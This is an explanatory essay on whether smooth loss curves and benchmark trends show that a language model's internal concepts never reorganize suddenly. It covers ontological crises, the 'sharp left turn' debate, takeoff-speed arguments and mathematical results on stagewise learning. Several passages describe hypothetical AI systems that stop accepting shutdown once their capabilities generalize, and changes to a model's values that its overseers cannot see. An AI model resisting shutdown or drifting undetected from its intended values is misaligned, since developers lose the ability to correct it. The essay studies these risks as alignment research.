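# Whether smooth loss curves and benchmark trends rule out sudden restructuring of an AI's internal world model

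## The argument from smooth curves and the terms it uses

The smoothness argument in AI safety holds that a model's internal concepts must change gradually because its measured performance does. A model's error on its training task usually falls along a smooth curve, and its scores on many tests rise steadily. Proponents conclude that there is no need to expect the concepts to reorganize suddenly and leave the model's learned values without the concepts they depend on. Others answer that the concepts could change a great deal while the curve stays smooth.

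### What a loss curve measures

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it on next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more probable. Training repeats these steps over a huge amount of text.

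The penalty for a single prediction is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.61. The average over all N tokens is the aggregate loss, the single number that a loss curve plots:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(correct token | preceding text)

Some writers prefer perplexity, e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* quotes a perplexity of 20.5 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on a standard collection of English text, which corresponds to an average loss of about 3.0 per word.

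Developers also save copies of the parameters at intervals. These copies, called checkpoints, let researchers later examine the model as it was when each copy was saved.

Larger models trained with more data and computing power reach a lower loss, and they do so predictably enough for researchers to fit a formula, known as a scaling law. A common form is L ≈ E + A·C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is the amount of computation, E is a floor that no amount of computation removes, and A and α come from the fit. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the part of the loss above the floor by about 11%. Since 2017 researchers have found regularities of this kind in language modelling, translation, speech recognition and image classification.

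A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, usually the share of correct answers. Benchmark trends plot those scores against model size or release date. Loss changes with every small shift in probability, whereas many benchmarks count only whether the final answer is right, so loss and benchmark scores can move quite differently.

### Concepts inside a model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output probabilities. Its representation of an input is the pattern of activations that encodes that input. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for one recognizable property, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. A system's world model is the internal structure it uses to represent how its domain works and to predict it.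 Its ontology is the set of concepts and relations that the world model uses to describe the domain.

Ontologies change in ordinary life too. Suppose a woman thinks she catches a cold every May. She expects a runny nose, and she keeps away from her elderly father so as not to infect him. Then a doctor tells her that she has hay fever. Her forecast hardly changes, since she still expects to sneeze in May. But she now attributes the sneezing to pollen and an immune reaction instead of a virus, and her rule about avoiding her father during her spring cold no longer applies, because she doesn't have a cold. If she had only learned that her colds last nine days instead of seven, her forecast would have become more accurate, but her concepts would have stayed the same. Restructuring means a change like the new diagnosis, which alters the concepts or the relations between them.

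### The worry

An artificial agent can end up in the same position with respect to its goal. De Blanc (2011) observed in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that when an agent upgrades its ontology, its original goal may no longer be well defined. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its goal ultimately refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, it has no obvious way to rank one state above another. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis and sketched a procedure for translating the old goal into the new terms. The paper also considers defining the goal in terms of the agent's raw inputs, which survive any change of ontology. De Blanc found that unsatisfactory because builders care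 about changes in the world, and an input signal is a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

De Blanc's agent has an explicit goal written by a programmer, whereas a language model's values come out of training. The worry applies to language models to the extent that their values depend on particular internal concepts, which is largely unknown.

De Blanc's account doesn't require the change to be quick. Speed matters because developers who see a slow drift can test the model along the way and correct it. The best-known claim that the dangerous change will be fast is called the "sharp left turn". The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines it as a scenario in which an AI's capabilities generalize across many domains during training, but alignment properties that held earlier (roughly, its pursuit of what its developers intended) do not generalize to those domains.

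The name comes from Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares argued that many different training tasks teach the same general lessons about thinking accurately, so capabilities are drawn towards a common core. That core doesn't determine what the system is trying to achieve, and nothing comparable draws its aims towards the ones the developers wanted. The post imagines a company that trains its systems to let operators remove them from video games. Once the systems generalize far beyond their training, they still reason well but no longer accept being shut down. The main precedent is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people for reproductive success, but people who came to understand this still invented condoms to prevent pregnancy.

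Soares describes a different mechanism from de Blanc's, in which the system can keep its concept of shutdown. As it becomes more capable, it has reasons to survive whatever its goal is, and it acts on those reasons over the habits it learned in training. A sudden change of ontology is one way learned values could fail during a leap in capability, but a sharp left turn could happen without one. Soares expects systems to improve on various measures of alignment before the turn, so such improvement would not reassure him. He concedes that sceptics may therefore stay sceptical until it is too late.

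Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that human evolution is a bad model for AI training. Animals learn a great deal within their lifetimes, but nearly all of it is lost when a generation dies, while selection changes inherited traits only slightly. Pope argued that humans pulled ahead of other animals for reasons specific to that arrangement. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, compared Soares's claim with the opposite one, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, and traced part of the disagreement to assumptions about how much autonomy and supervision the AI has. Byrnes was mostly pessimistic, but he defined the turn as a transition to systems that keep learning on their own without limit, which need not happen overnight and has little to do with scaling. If that is the danger, the loss curves of today's models are only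 weak evidence about it.

### The argument in premises

Written out, the smoothness argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Aggregate loss falls smoothly as training proceeds and as models grow, and benchmark scores rise smoothly.
2. A sudden restructuring of a model's ontology would produce a visible break in those curves.
3. Therefore no sudden restructuring takes place.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Most defenders would accept the weaker claim that smooth curves make restructuring less likely, but that claim relies just as much on the link between the curve and the model's concepts. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of P(smooth curve | restructuring) to P(smooth curve | no restructuring). If restructuring would nearly always disturb the curve, the ratio is close to zero and a smooth curve is strong evidence against restructuring. If the curve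 would look the same either way, the ratio is one and the curve provides no evidence.

Behaviour across model sizes and releases is mostly evidence about whether the curves are smooth, because some scores jump where the loss does not. The assumed link between the curves and a model's concepts can be tested in several ways. Mathematics can settle whether many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth total. Comparing equally accurate models shows whether the same loss can occur with quite different internal structures. In small networks, researchers can work out what the model has learned and check the timing against the loss. Observing language models during training tests the argument's conclusion directly, at least for structures that current tools can find. The premises do not cover whether a changed representation amounts to a changed ontology. Applying the argument to future systems also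 requires assuming that they will resemble the ones already measured.

### Gradualists and their critics

The classic defence of gradual progress is about AI's effects on the world and bears only indirectly on what happens inside models. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a powerful system is easier to build than the system itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and it will already have large effects. He also forecast that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

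Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic, answered the essay passage by passage in September 2021, then debated Christiano in a chat for a few hours (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He granted that every process has some step which is "continuous on some level" but denied that this settled anything. His example was a nuclear pile, where slightly raising the number of further neutrons each neutron produces, from 0.999 to 1.001, turns a reaction that dies down into one that keeps growing. Christiano described models that get "better and more useful with each doubling", and he pressed Yudkowsky to name in advance something that would jump.

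In a passage of his essay that Yudkowsky quotes in his reply, Christiano explains why humans so abruptly outstripped chimpanzees. He says evolution changes smoothly on the measure it is optimizing but "can change extremely rapidly on other metrics". AI developers optimize for usefulness, so on this account usefulness should grow smoothly. Applied to training, the same principle gives a reason to expect a smooth loss curve, because gradient descent optimizes the loss, but no reason to expect smooth change in the arrangement of a model's concepts, which nobody is optimizing. Christiano did not draw this consequence, but it limits how far his gradualism can support the smoothness argument.

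In the comments under the transcript, Matthew Barnett posted a graph of language-model perplexity, a measure calculated from loss, on which GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. Gwern replied that the number had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered, and that nobody had used the trend to predict which abilities would appear at which perplexity. Gwern described progress as "made out of stacked sigmoids", a series of S-shaped advances that looks like a steady trend as long as new ones keep arriving. Yudkowsky suspected a "shell game" in which capabilities jump, someone points to a line that stayed smooth, and the audience is told to expect smooth capabilities. Christiano called the charge "totally bogus". He was happy to use his trends to predict jobs done, money earned or any existing benchmark, and he doubted that his critics could predict any of these. Barnett found it a little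 suspicious that the supposedly discontinuous thing was hard to measure while the continuous one was not.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event to forecast, an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result favors Yudkowsky on the pace of progress, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the models changed abruptly along the way.

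The two positions are also closer than their labels suggest. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Alexander illustrated Yudkowsky's point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same.

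In September 2022, the AI safety researchers Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda made an argument much closer to the smoothness argument in their post *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*. They discussed seven tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, on which scores rose sharply at a certain model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) had used the term "emergent" for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On these seven tasks, the log-probability that the models gave to the correct answers rose smoothly across model sizes. Perez and Nanda concluded that developers might foresee dangerous behaviour, such as power-seeking, by watching its probability rise before it appears in generated text. They later clarified that the method could indicate whether such behaviour was coming, but not when.

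Christiano defended the post in its comments, calling the smooth graphs "good evidence that there are much smoother underlying changes in the model". Gwern saw no reason to favor that interpretation and asked, "Why can't it reflect a non-smooth underlying change in the model first?" Researchers already knew of one abrupt internal change, the formation of induction heads (components that continue repeated patterns), which causes only a slight bump in the loss. Gwern also noted that the post showed smooth probability curves for tasks where scores jumped, but no such curves for tasks where scores stayed flat. If the curves for the flat tasks are also smooth, smoothness can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

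Christiano, the post's leading defender, replied that induction contributes little to the total loss, so its arrival is a blip on the overall curve but a big jump on some subtasks. He added that larger models probably undergo many such events with no visible blip. He thus gave up the second premise for aggregate loss, but kept the more specific claim that when probability and accuracy on the same task both improve, a single gradual process most likely lies behind both. Nanda, the post's co-author, did not believe that smooth curves rule out abrupt internal change. He commented that he expected phase changes, meaning qualitative changes concentrated in a short stretch of training or scale, "to be a big deal".

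### Three clocks and three levels

People in this debate often mean different things by "sudden". A change can be sudden within one training run, measured in training steps. It can be sudden across model sizes, when a model of one size lacks something that the next size up has. Or it can be sudden between released systems, which is where the public sees it. Some people look for the change in an aggregate score, others in one specific behaviour or in the model's internals.

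| | Aggregate score | Specific behaviour | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Within a training run** | Loss at successive checkpoints | Accuracy on one task at successive checkpoints | Features and circuits at successive checkpoints |
| **Across model sizes** | Scaling law | Size at which models first succeed at a task | The same feature or circuit in small and large models |
| **Between released systems** | Average benchmark score by release date | Tasks that a new system can do and its predecessor could not | Seldom open to outsiders, since developers of the strongest models keep the parameters private |

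The smoothness argument infers from smooth loss curves and benchmark trends that an AI's internal world model has not suddenly restructured. Evidence from small models suggests that this conclusion does not readily follow. The shallow networks in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau* (2025) develop partial solutions to their tasks, and their internal states change markedly, while the loss barely moves. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of small language models into developmental stages by tracking a geometric property of the loss around the current parameters, which provides information that the loss value alone does not.

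It is no safer to assume that a change that is gradual or sudden across training steps will also be so across model sizes or releases. Developers train models at widely spaced sizes, say one, ten and a hundred billion parameters, so a change can appear as a single jump even if models of intermediate size would show it to be gradual. Successive releases usually differ in data and training method as well as in size. Even within one run, the choice of axis affects how sudden a change looks. A change that lasts from step 10,000 to step 20,000 of a million-step run fills 1% of a linear axis and about 5% of a logarithmic one.

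Whether an abrupt change could harm a model's values also depends on when it happens. Developers generally train a language model on raw text first (pretraining) and shape its behavior afterwards. A reorganization early in pretraining happens before the model has any trained values to disturb. A reorganization during further training, after the model had learned how to behave, would be much closer to de Blanc's crisis.

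## How many abrupt changes can add up to a smooth loss curve

A loss curve can stay smooth through many sudden internal changes because aggregate loss averages over millions of predictions. A model can suddenly become much better at one small group of them while the average hardly moves. If such improvements keep happening throughout training, the average falls steadily even though no single group improves steadily.

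### A sum of S-shaped curves

Suppose the tokens of a test set fall into groups, each depending on one thing the model has to learn, such as closing a bracket or continuing a list of dates. Group k makes up a fraction p_k of the tokens. Its loss sits on a plateau, drops by Δ_k around time t_k, and levels off again. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a standard S-shaped curve, can describe the drop. The aggregate loss is then

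L(t) = E + Σ p_k · Δ_k · [1 − σ((t − t_k)/w_k)]

where E is the loss that remains once the model has learned everything, and w_k sets how long each drop lasts. If w_k is very small, every term is close to a vertical step.

The sum can still look smooth because each step lowers the total loss only in proportion to how common its group is. If a thousand equal steps together lower the loss by 3 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), each contributes 0.003 nats. The steps must also come at different times. The slope of the curve at any moment depends on how many groups are dropping, so it changes slowly if the drops start at well-spread times. If a third of the thousand steps came at once, the curve would drop suddenly by 1 nat. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence against a large number of improvements happening at once.

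Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 small tasks and tracked the loss on each one. In each task, the network had to determine whether two particular bits in a longer string contained an odd number of ones. Some tasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each task fell abruptly at its own time, generally earlier for the more frequent tasks, while the weighted average declined smoothly. The transition in the average was 22.6 times as broad as that on the median task.

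### Why gradient descent waits and then moves quickly

In one simple case, the S-shape follows directly from the equations of gradient descent. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by a series of matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the extra layers change how the network learns.

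The method splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode has a strength s, which measures how strongly one pattern in the input predicts one pattern in the output. For suitably prepared data and starting weights, the modes do not interact. A network with one hidden layer then handles each mode through two weights in series: a leads into the hidden layer and b leads out of it. Their product u = ab is what the network has learned of the mode so far, and training pushes it towards s:

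τ · da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ · db/dt = a(s − ab)

The constant τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other weight, so when both are close to zero neither moves much, even though the error is at its largest. If a and b start out equal, the product obeys τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u), and the solution from a starting value u₀ is

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1) · e^(−2st/τ)]

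This is the logistic curve again. With s = 1 and u₀ equal to one millionth, u takes 5.8τ to reach 10% of its final value, then only another 2.2τ to go from 10% to 90%. A network with a single layer of weights would instead follow τ · du/dt = s − u, so it would learn fastest at the start and have no plateau.

The halfway point comes at roughly (τ/2s) · ln(s/u₀), so the network learns a mode of twice the strength in about half the time. Data with modes of many strengths will therefore produce drops at many different times, as they must for the total loss to look smooth. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that the formula also holds approximately for linear networks that start from small random weights, and for a nonlinear network on the same task. They warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the problem.

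The same equations also partly support gradualists by showing that an abrupt drop in the loss can have a gradual, detectable cause. While u is small, it grows by a constant factor per unit of time, so an observer who could measure u on a logarithmic scale would see steady growth throughout the plateau, long before the loss fell.

The plateau lies near the saddle at a = b = 0, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in at least one direction. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* that deep linear networks with very small starting weights pass close to a sequence of saddles, using one or more additional independent patterns after each. They proved this only for the path from the first saddle to the second. In one of their experiments, a network had to reconstruct a matrix made of three such patterns, and its loss went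 through three plateaus. They also showed that wide networks with larger starting weights begin close to a minimum and far from any saddle, and their loss then falls exponentially with no plateaus. The same network can therefore learn in stages or smoothly, depending on its starting weights.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended the analysis to convolutional networks and to attention, which language models use to move information between tokens. A solution at which a small network would stop learning also exists inside a larger network, where it is typically a saddle. Near that saddle, the larger network behaves as if most of its units were missing. During each rapid drop in loss, the network starts using one or a few more neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, which changes how it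 computes its answer as well as how accurate the answer is.

Zhang and colleagues also worked out when the stages become less distinct. In linear networks, modes of equal strength are learned at the same time, which removes every plateau except the first. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, and so do additional heads in a simplified attention model. Their detailed account of the dynamics covers two-layer networks. For deeper networks, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training as an open problem, and *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves results only about the first escape from a saddle.

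Curvature measurements are a more direct check. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) reports that the loss curved downwards in at least one direction during a training plateau, so the model was at a saddle, not a minimum. In one setting, an internal signal of the coming solution became detectable at about step 2,750, but the loss did not drop until about step 8,700. The local learning coefficient, which Hoogland and colleagues used to identify developmental stages, also tracks the shape of the loss landscape during training.

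### The quantization model

Staggered drops can produce a smooth curve, but scaling laws are specifically power laws. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation for this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They supposed that predicting text requires a countable set of indivisible skills or pieces of knowledge, called quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. In their model, networks learn the quanta in order of usefulness. How often predictions rely on each quantum follows a power law, so a few quanta are used constantly and a great many are used rarely.

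Number the quanta from most to least frequent. The share of tokens that depend on quantum k is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to one. Assume for simplicity that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount Δ, down to E. A network that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra Δ on every token that depends on a later one:

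L_n = E + Δ · Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ E + Δ · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

The last step replaces the sum over the unlearned tail with an integral, which gives a power law in n even though each quantum is either learned completely or not at all. The nth quantum removes about α/n of the loss still above the floor, so the jumps become relatively smaller as n grows. With α = 0.083, roughly the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured for language models, the thousandth quantum removes less than 0.01% of that remaining loss.

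Further assumptions connect n to the quantities developers control. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size and the exponent for size is α. If a network must see a fixed number of examples of a quantum before learning it, the exponent for data is α/(α+1). The same exponent applies to training steps if rarer quanta take proportionally longer to learn.

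Michaud and colleagues confirmed this mechanism on an artificial dataset built to include it. The dataset contained 500 subtasks, each of which was to compute the parity of 3 bits out of 100, and the subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Individual subtasks went from unsolved to solved at a particular network size, amount of data or point in training. The mean loss followed a power law in each of these three variables.

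The results for language models were less clear. The team recorded losses on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a set of open models of different sizes from the research group EleutherAI. On some tokens the loss fell sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several. To explain this, the team proposed that most tokens rely on many quanta at once. That would reconcile the results with the hypothesis, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to approximate any gradual curve.

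The team then grouped 10,000 tokens by which of the smallest model's parameters affected their loss. Many groups were recognizably coherent, including one for continuing a numerical sequence. The group sizes fell off with a slope of about −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the match is only weak support for the theory. The team says its riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and concedes that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation.

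### What later work has confirmed and disputed

A later paper, *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025), proves a version of the aggregation argument for two-layer networks that learn a target function made of many components. If component p has weight p^(−β), the network learns it at a time proportional to p^β, making little progress on it before a rapid transition. The total error still falls as a power law. The proof shows, rather than assumes, that the components become nearly independent during training, provided that the inputs are random and unstructured and the components do not overlap. For the parity tasks, *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) calculates the complete scaling curves, including constant factors.

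The specific formulas have held up less well. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. The paper proposes a Domino model instead, in which each skill starts to be learned once the previous one is complete. It predicts equal exponents for size and steps, which seems closer to published results. It still assumes discrete skills but changes the order and timing of learning. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also starts from discrete skills and derives a joint scaling law for model size and the amount of distinct data, assuming that repeated passes over the same text add no new rare skills.

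Another objection is that skills may not be independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the model usually treats quanta as separate, additive contributions, and that the groups researchers find afterwards often match no interpretable skill. Minniti and colleagues added prerequisites to the model, so that a network learns a skill sooner if many examples need it and if the skills it already has make the new one easier to learn. One task in their experiments required two ingredients. Its loss fell to an intermediate plateau when the network learned one, then collapsed when it learned the other.

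They also varied how often the simple tasks and the composite tasks built on them appeared. When both were about equally common, the network learned the simple tasks first. When the composite tasks were five times as common, it learned most of them before the simple ones, apparently by a more direct route. A network can thus reach the same answers by different routes, depending on its data. They have not tested the theory on natural language, and they left open whether it holds for complex skills that develop gradually.

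In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter language model five times and tracked the loss on each of one million tokens in context. Many tokens' curves rose or fell suddenly while the average declined smoothly. Chance could produce some of these jumps, but their timing was largely repeatable across runs. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its own curve in another run than to 99.93% of the other tokens' curves.

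*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most ambitious test so far. The researchers trained models of up to 6 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens of text, in more than 110 runs, and fitted an S-curve to the loss on each test token. The drops in loss had similar shapes once their midpoints were lined up, and the midpoints followed a heavy-tailed, roughly power-law distribution. Combining one average drop with that distribution reproduced the slope of the aggregate loss, whether plotted against training steps, data or model size. The researchers then gave more weight to training text whose tokens were due to be learned in a chosen period, and the loss fell 11% faster.

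This is strong evidence that smooth loss curves can conceal staggered, localized improvements in real language models, but weaker evidence about what causes them. Wang and colleagues present the S-curve as a convenient summary of noisy data and do not claim that learning follows it exactly. A drop in loss on one token also doesn't show that a concept has just appeared, since the structure behind it may already have been growing, as u does in a deep linear network.

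### Smooth sums of gradual parts

A smooth total is equally compatible with parts that are all smooth. Suppose each component of the loss decays exponentially from the first step, with no plateau and no sudden drop, and the components decay at different rates λ. If the weight on each rate is proportional to λ^(α−1), then

∫₀^∞ λ^(α−1) · e^(−λt) dλ = Γ(α) · t^(−α)

where Γ(α) is a constant. The total is an exact power law with nothing abrupt anywhere in it.

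Some established theories explain scaling without any restructuring. Kernel methods predict the loss from a fixed set of features, so the system learns only how much to rely on each one. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) uses only measurable statistics of the text to predict how loss falls with more data. The quantization model therefore shows that abrupt learning could produce a scaling law, but a power law alone doesn't establish that it did, and the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to one. It is easier to determine how large a change the curve could conceal.

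### How large a change the curve can hide

Imagine a concept that matters for 1 token in 100,000. When the model learns it, the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 1, which means that the probability of the correct token rises from under 1% to about 37%. The aggregate loss moves by

(1/100,000) × (5 − 1) = 0.00004 nats

Whether anyone could see this change depends on the test set. Suppose it has 10 million tokens, about as many as in the Pythia study, and that losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 3 nats. If the tokens are independent, the standard error of the average is 3/√10,000,000, or about 0.00095 nats, which is 24 times the change. In real text, neighbouring tokens are correlated, which makes the error larger.

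Testing both checkpoints on the same tokens greatly reduces the noise, because a token that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out. If only the concept changed between the checkpoints, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.000004 nats, and the concept's effect would be easy to detect at ten times that size. In practice, training alters nearly every prediction a little. If those other changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats per token, the standard error is about 0.000095 nats, and the concept's effect is again too small to detect. More test tokens would reduce the error in the total change, but we still couldn't tell how much of that change came from this concept.

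The change is obvious on the affected tokens. The test set contains about 100 of them, and their average loss has fallen by 4 nats, many times the sampling error for that number of tokens. Finding these tokens is difficult without already knowing the concept, but methods such as POLCA try to do so.

A concept that matters for 10% of tokens and changes their loss by only 0.3 nats changes the average loss by 0.03 nats. That is more than 30 times the standard error for a single checkpoint on the same test set, so the change would be a visible step in the curve if it happened over a short stretch of training.

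Here gradualists have a real result. If a curve shows no sudden drop larger than ε, then any sudden improvement that affects a fraction p of the tokens can lower their loss by at most ε/p on average, as long as no simultaneous deterioration masks it. The following limits apply to a curve that could hide a drop of 0.001 nats:

| Share of tokens affected | Largest hidden drop in their average loss | Typical rise in the probability of the correct token |
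|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 nats | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1 nats | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1 nat | 2.7-fold |
| 0.01% | 10 nats | 22,000-fold |

A smooth loss curve thus limits sudden changes that affect a model's predictions both often and by a large amount. If a model abruptly overhauled concepts it uses in every other sentence, and predicted much better or worse as a result, its loss would change abruptly too. Some of the more dramatic accounts of a world model reorganizing all at once involve this kind of change, and smooth curves are good evidence against them.

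Cancellation weakens the limit somewhat. The curve shows only the net change, so a sudden improvement on some tokens could hide a sudden setback on others. *Rho-1* (2024) followed a language model through further training on mathematical text and found that the loss rose on 12% of the test tokens while the average fell. Chang and colleagues likewise found tokens that models learned and later forgot. But nothing in particular about gradient descent should make improvements and setbacks cancel exactly, so a large reorganization would probably still affect the curve. Even if they did cancel exactly, comparing losses token by token would reveal them.

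The limit leaves a bigger gap for rare concepts. How often a concept appears in ordinary text is a poor guide to its importance to a model's values. Passages about an AI accepting or resisting shutdown may well be as rare as the concept in the first example, and a model's grasp of them could change completely without visibly affecting the aggregate loss. The limit also applies only to changes that affect prediction. A reorganization like the hay fever diagnosis would hardly change the loss, however often the model used the concepts involved.

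## Models that predict equally well but represent the world differently

Averaging is only one reason why a loss curve can miss a change in a model's concepts. Another is that two models can have equal loss on every individual token and still compute their predictions in different ways. A loss value determines fairly little about a model's internal structure, so the structure can change without altering the loss. This makes the second premise of the smoothness argument much less safe than it would be if loss determined structure.

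### What equal loss guarantees

The expected cross-entropy loss of a model q splits into two parts:

L(q) = H(p) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

Here p is the true distribution of the next token given the preceding text, and H(p) is its entropy, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The floor E in a scaling law estimates H(p). The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) · log[p(y)/q(y)], averaged over contexts. It is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones, so two models at the floor make identical predictions.

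Models with the same loss can be wrong in different ways if that loss is above the lowest achievable loss. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time. One model gives tea 80% and coffee 20%, while another gives the reverse. Both have an average loss 0.22 nats above the minimum, but they disagree about which word is more likely.

Pinsker's inequality limits this disagreement. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, and which runs from 0 to 1:

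TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p ‖ q)/2)

The same bound holds for averages over contexts. On average, a model 0.02 nats above the floor is within √0.01 = 0.1 of the truth, so two such models differ by at most 0.2. At 0.5 nats above the floor, each model may be 0.5 away from the truth, so the bound on their difference is 1, which is the largest possible value and gives no information. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a bound of the same type to show that when the divergence is small enough, no test on a short run of tokens can reliably distinguish a model's text from real text. Developers can only estimate the floor from fitted curves, so they don't know exactly how tight these guarantees are for a given model.

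### From similar predictions to similar representations

Two models might make almost identical predictions and still represent their inputs differently. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies this for models that turn an input x into a vector f(x), the activations in the last layer, and give each possible output y a vector g(y) of the same dimension M. The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Many image classifiers have this form, as do language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

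An older theorem shows that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and output, then their last-layer representations are related by f(x) = A·f′(x) for some invertible matrix A. The theorem requires that the vectors use all M dimensions, a condition known as diversity. The two ontologies then differ only slightly, because if a linear formula can extract a property from one representation, another linear formula can extract it from the other.

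Nielsen and colleagues proved that this conclusion does not hold when the predictions are merely close in KL divergence. With at least M + 1 possible outputs, two models can have an arbitrarily small divergence even though their last-layer representations are far from linearly related. In the main construction, every output vector has the same length ρ, and each input's vector is closest in direction to the vector of the output it should produce. The second model assigns the same output vectors to different outputs and moves each input's vector to match. Both models then give the highest probability to the same output for every input, but outputs whose vectors are close together in one model can be far apart in the other. As ρ grows, both models put nearly all the probability on that output, so the divergence shrinks to zero while the two arrangements stay just as different. In a simulation,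 raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which equals 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

The models still disagree about outputs to which both give almost no probability, but these outputs hardly affect the loss. Comparing log-probabilities, where the gap between one in a million and one in a billion is large, does guarantee similar representations under certain conditions. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much the difference between them varies across inputs and across outputs. If that distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a dissimilarity of 0 means the representations are equivalent. The comparison must include all but one of the outputs, and the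 theorem has further technical conditions. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is about 0.0003 for a model with 1,600 dimensions, the width of the largest GPT-2.

The team also trained the same image classifier repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with only two dimensions in the last layer. In one run, the truck images lay between automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between automobiles and horses. The two models had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, despite their different internals. They don't illustrate the theorem well, though, because their predictions also differed a lot, with a divergence of about 1.1 nats.

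A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), makes the point more convincingly with a simpler distance, the root-mean-square difference between the models' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). A small logit distance guarantees similar last-layer representations. KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no probability falls below some value τ, but the squared distance can be up to 4(ln τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

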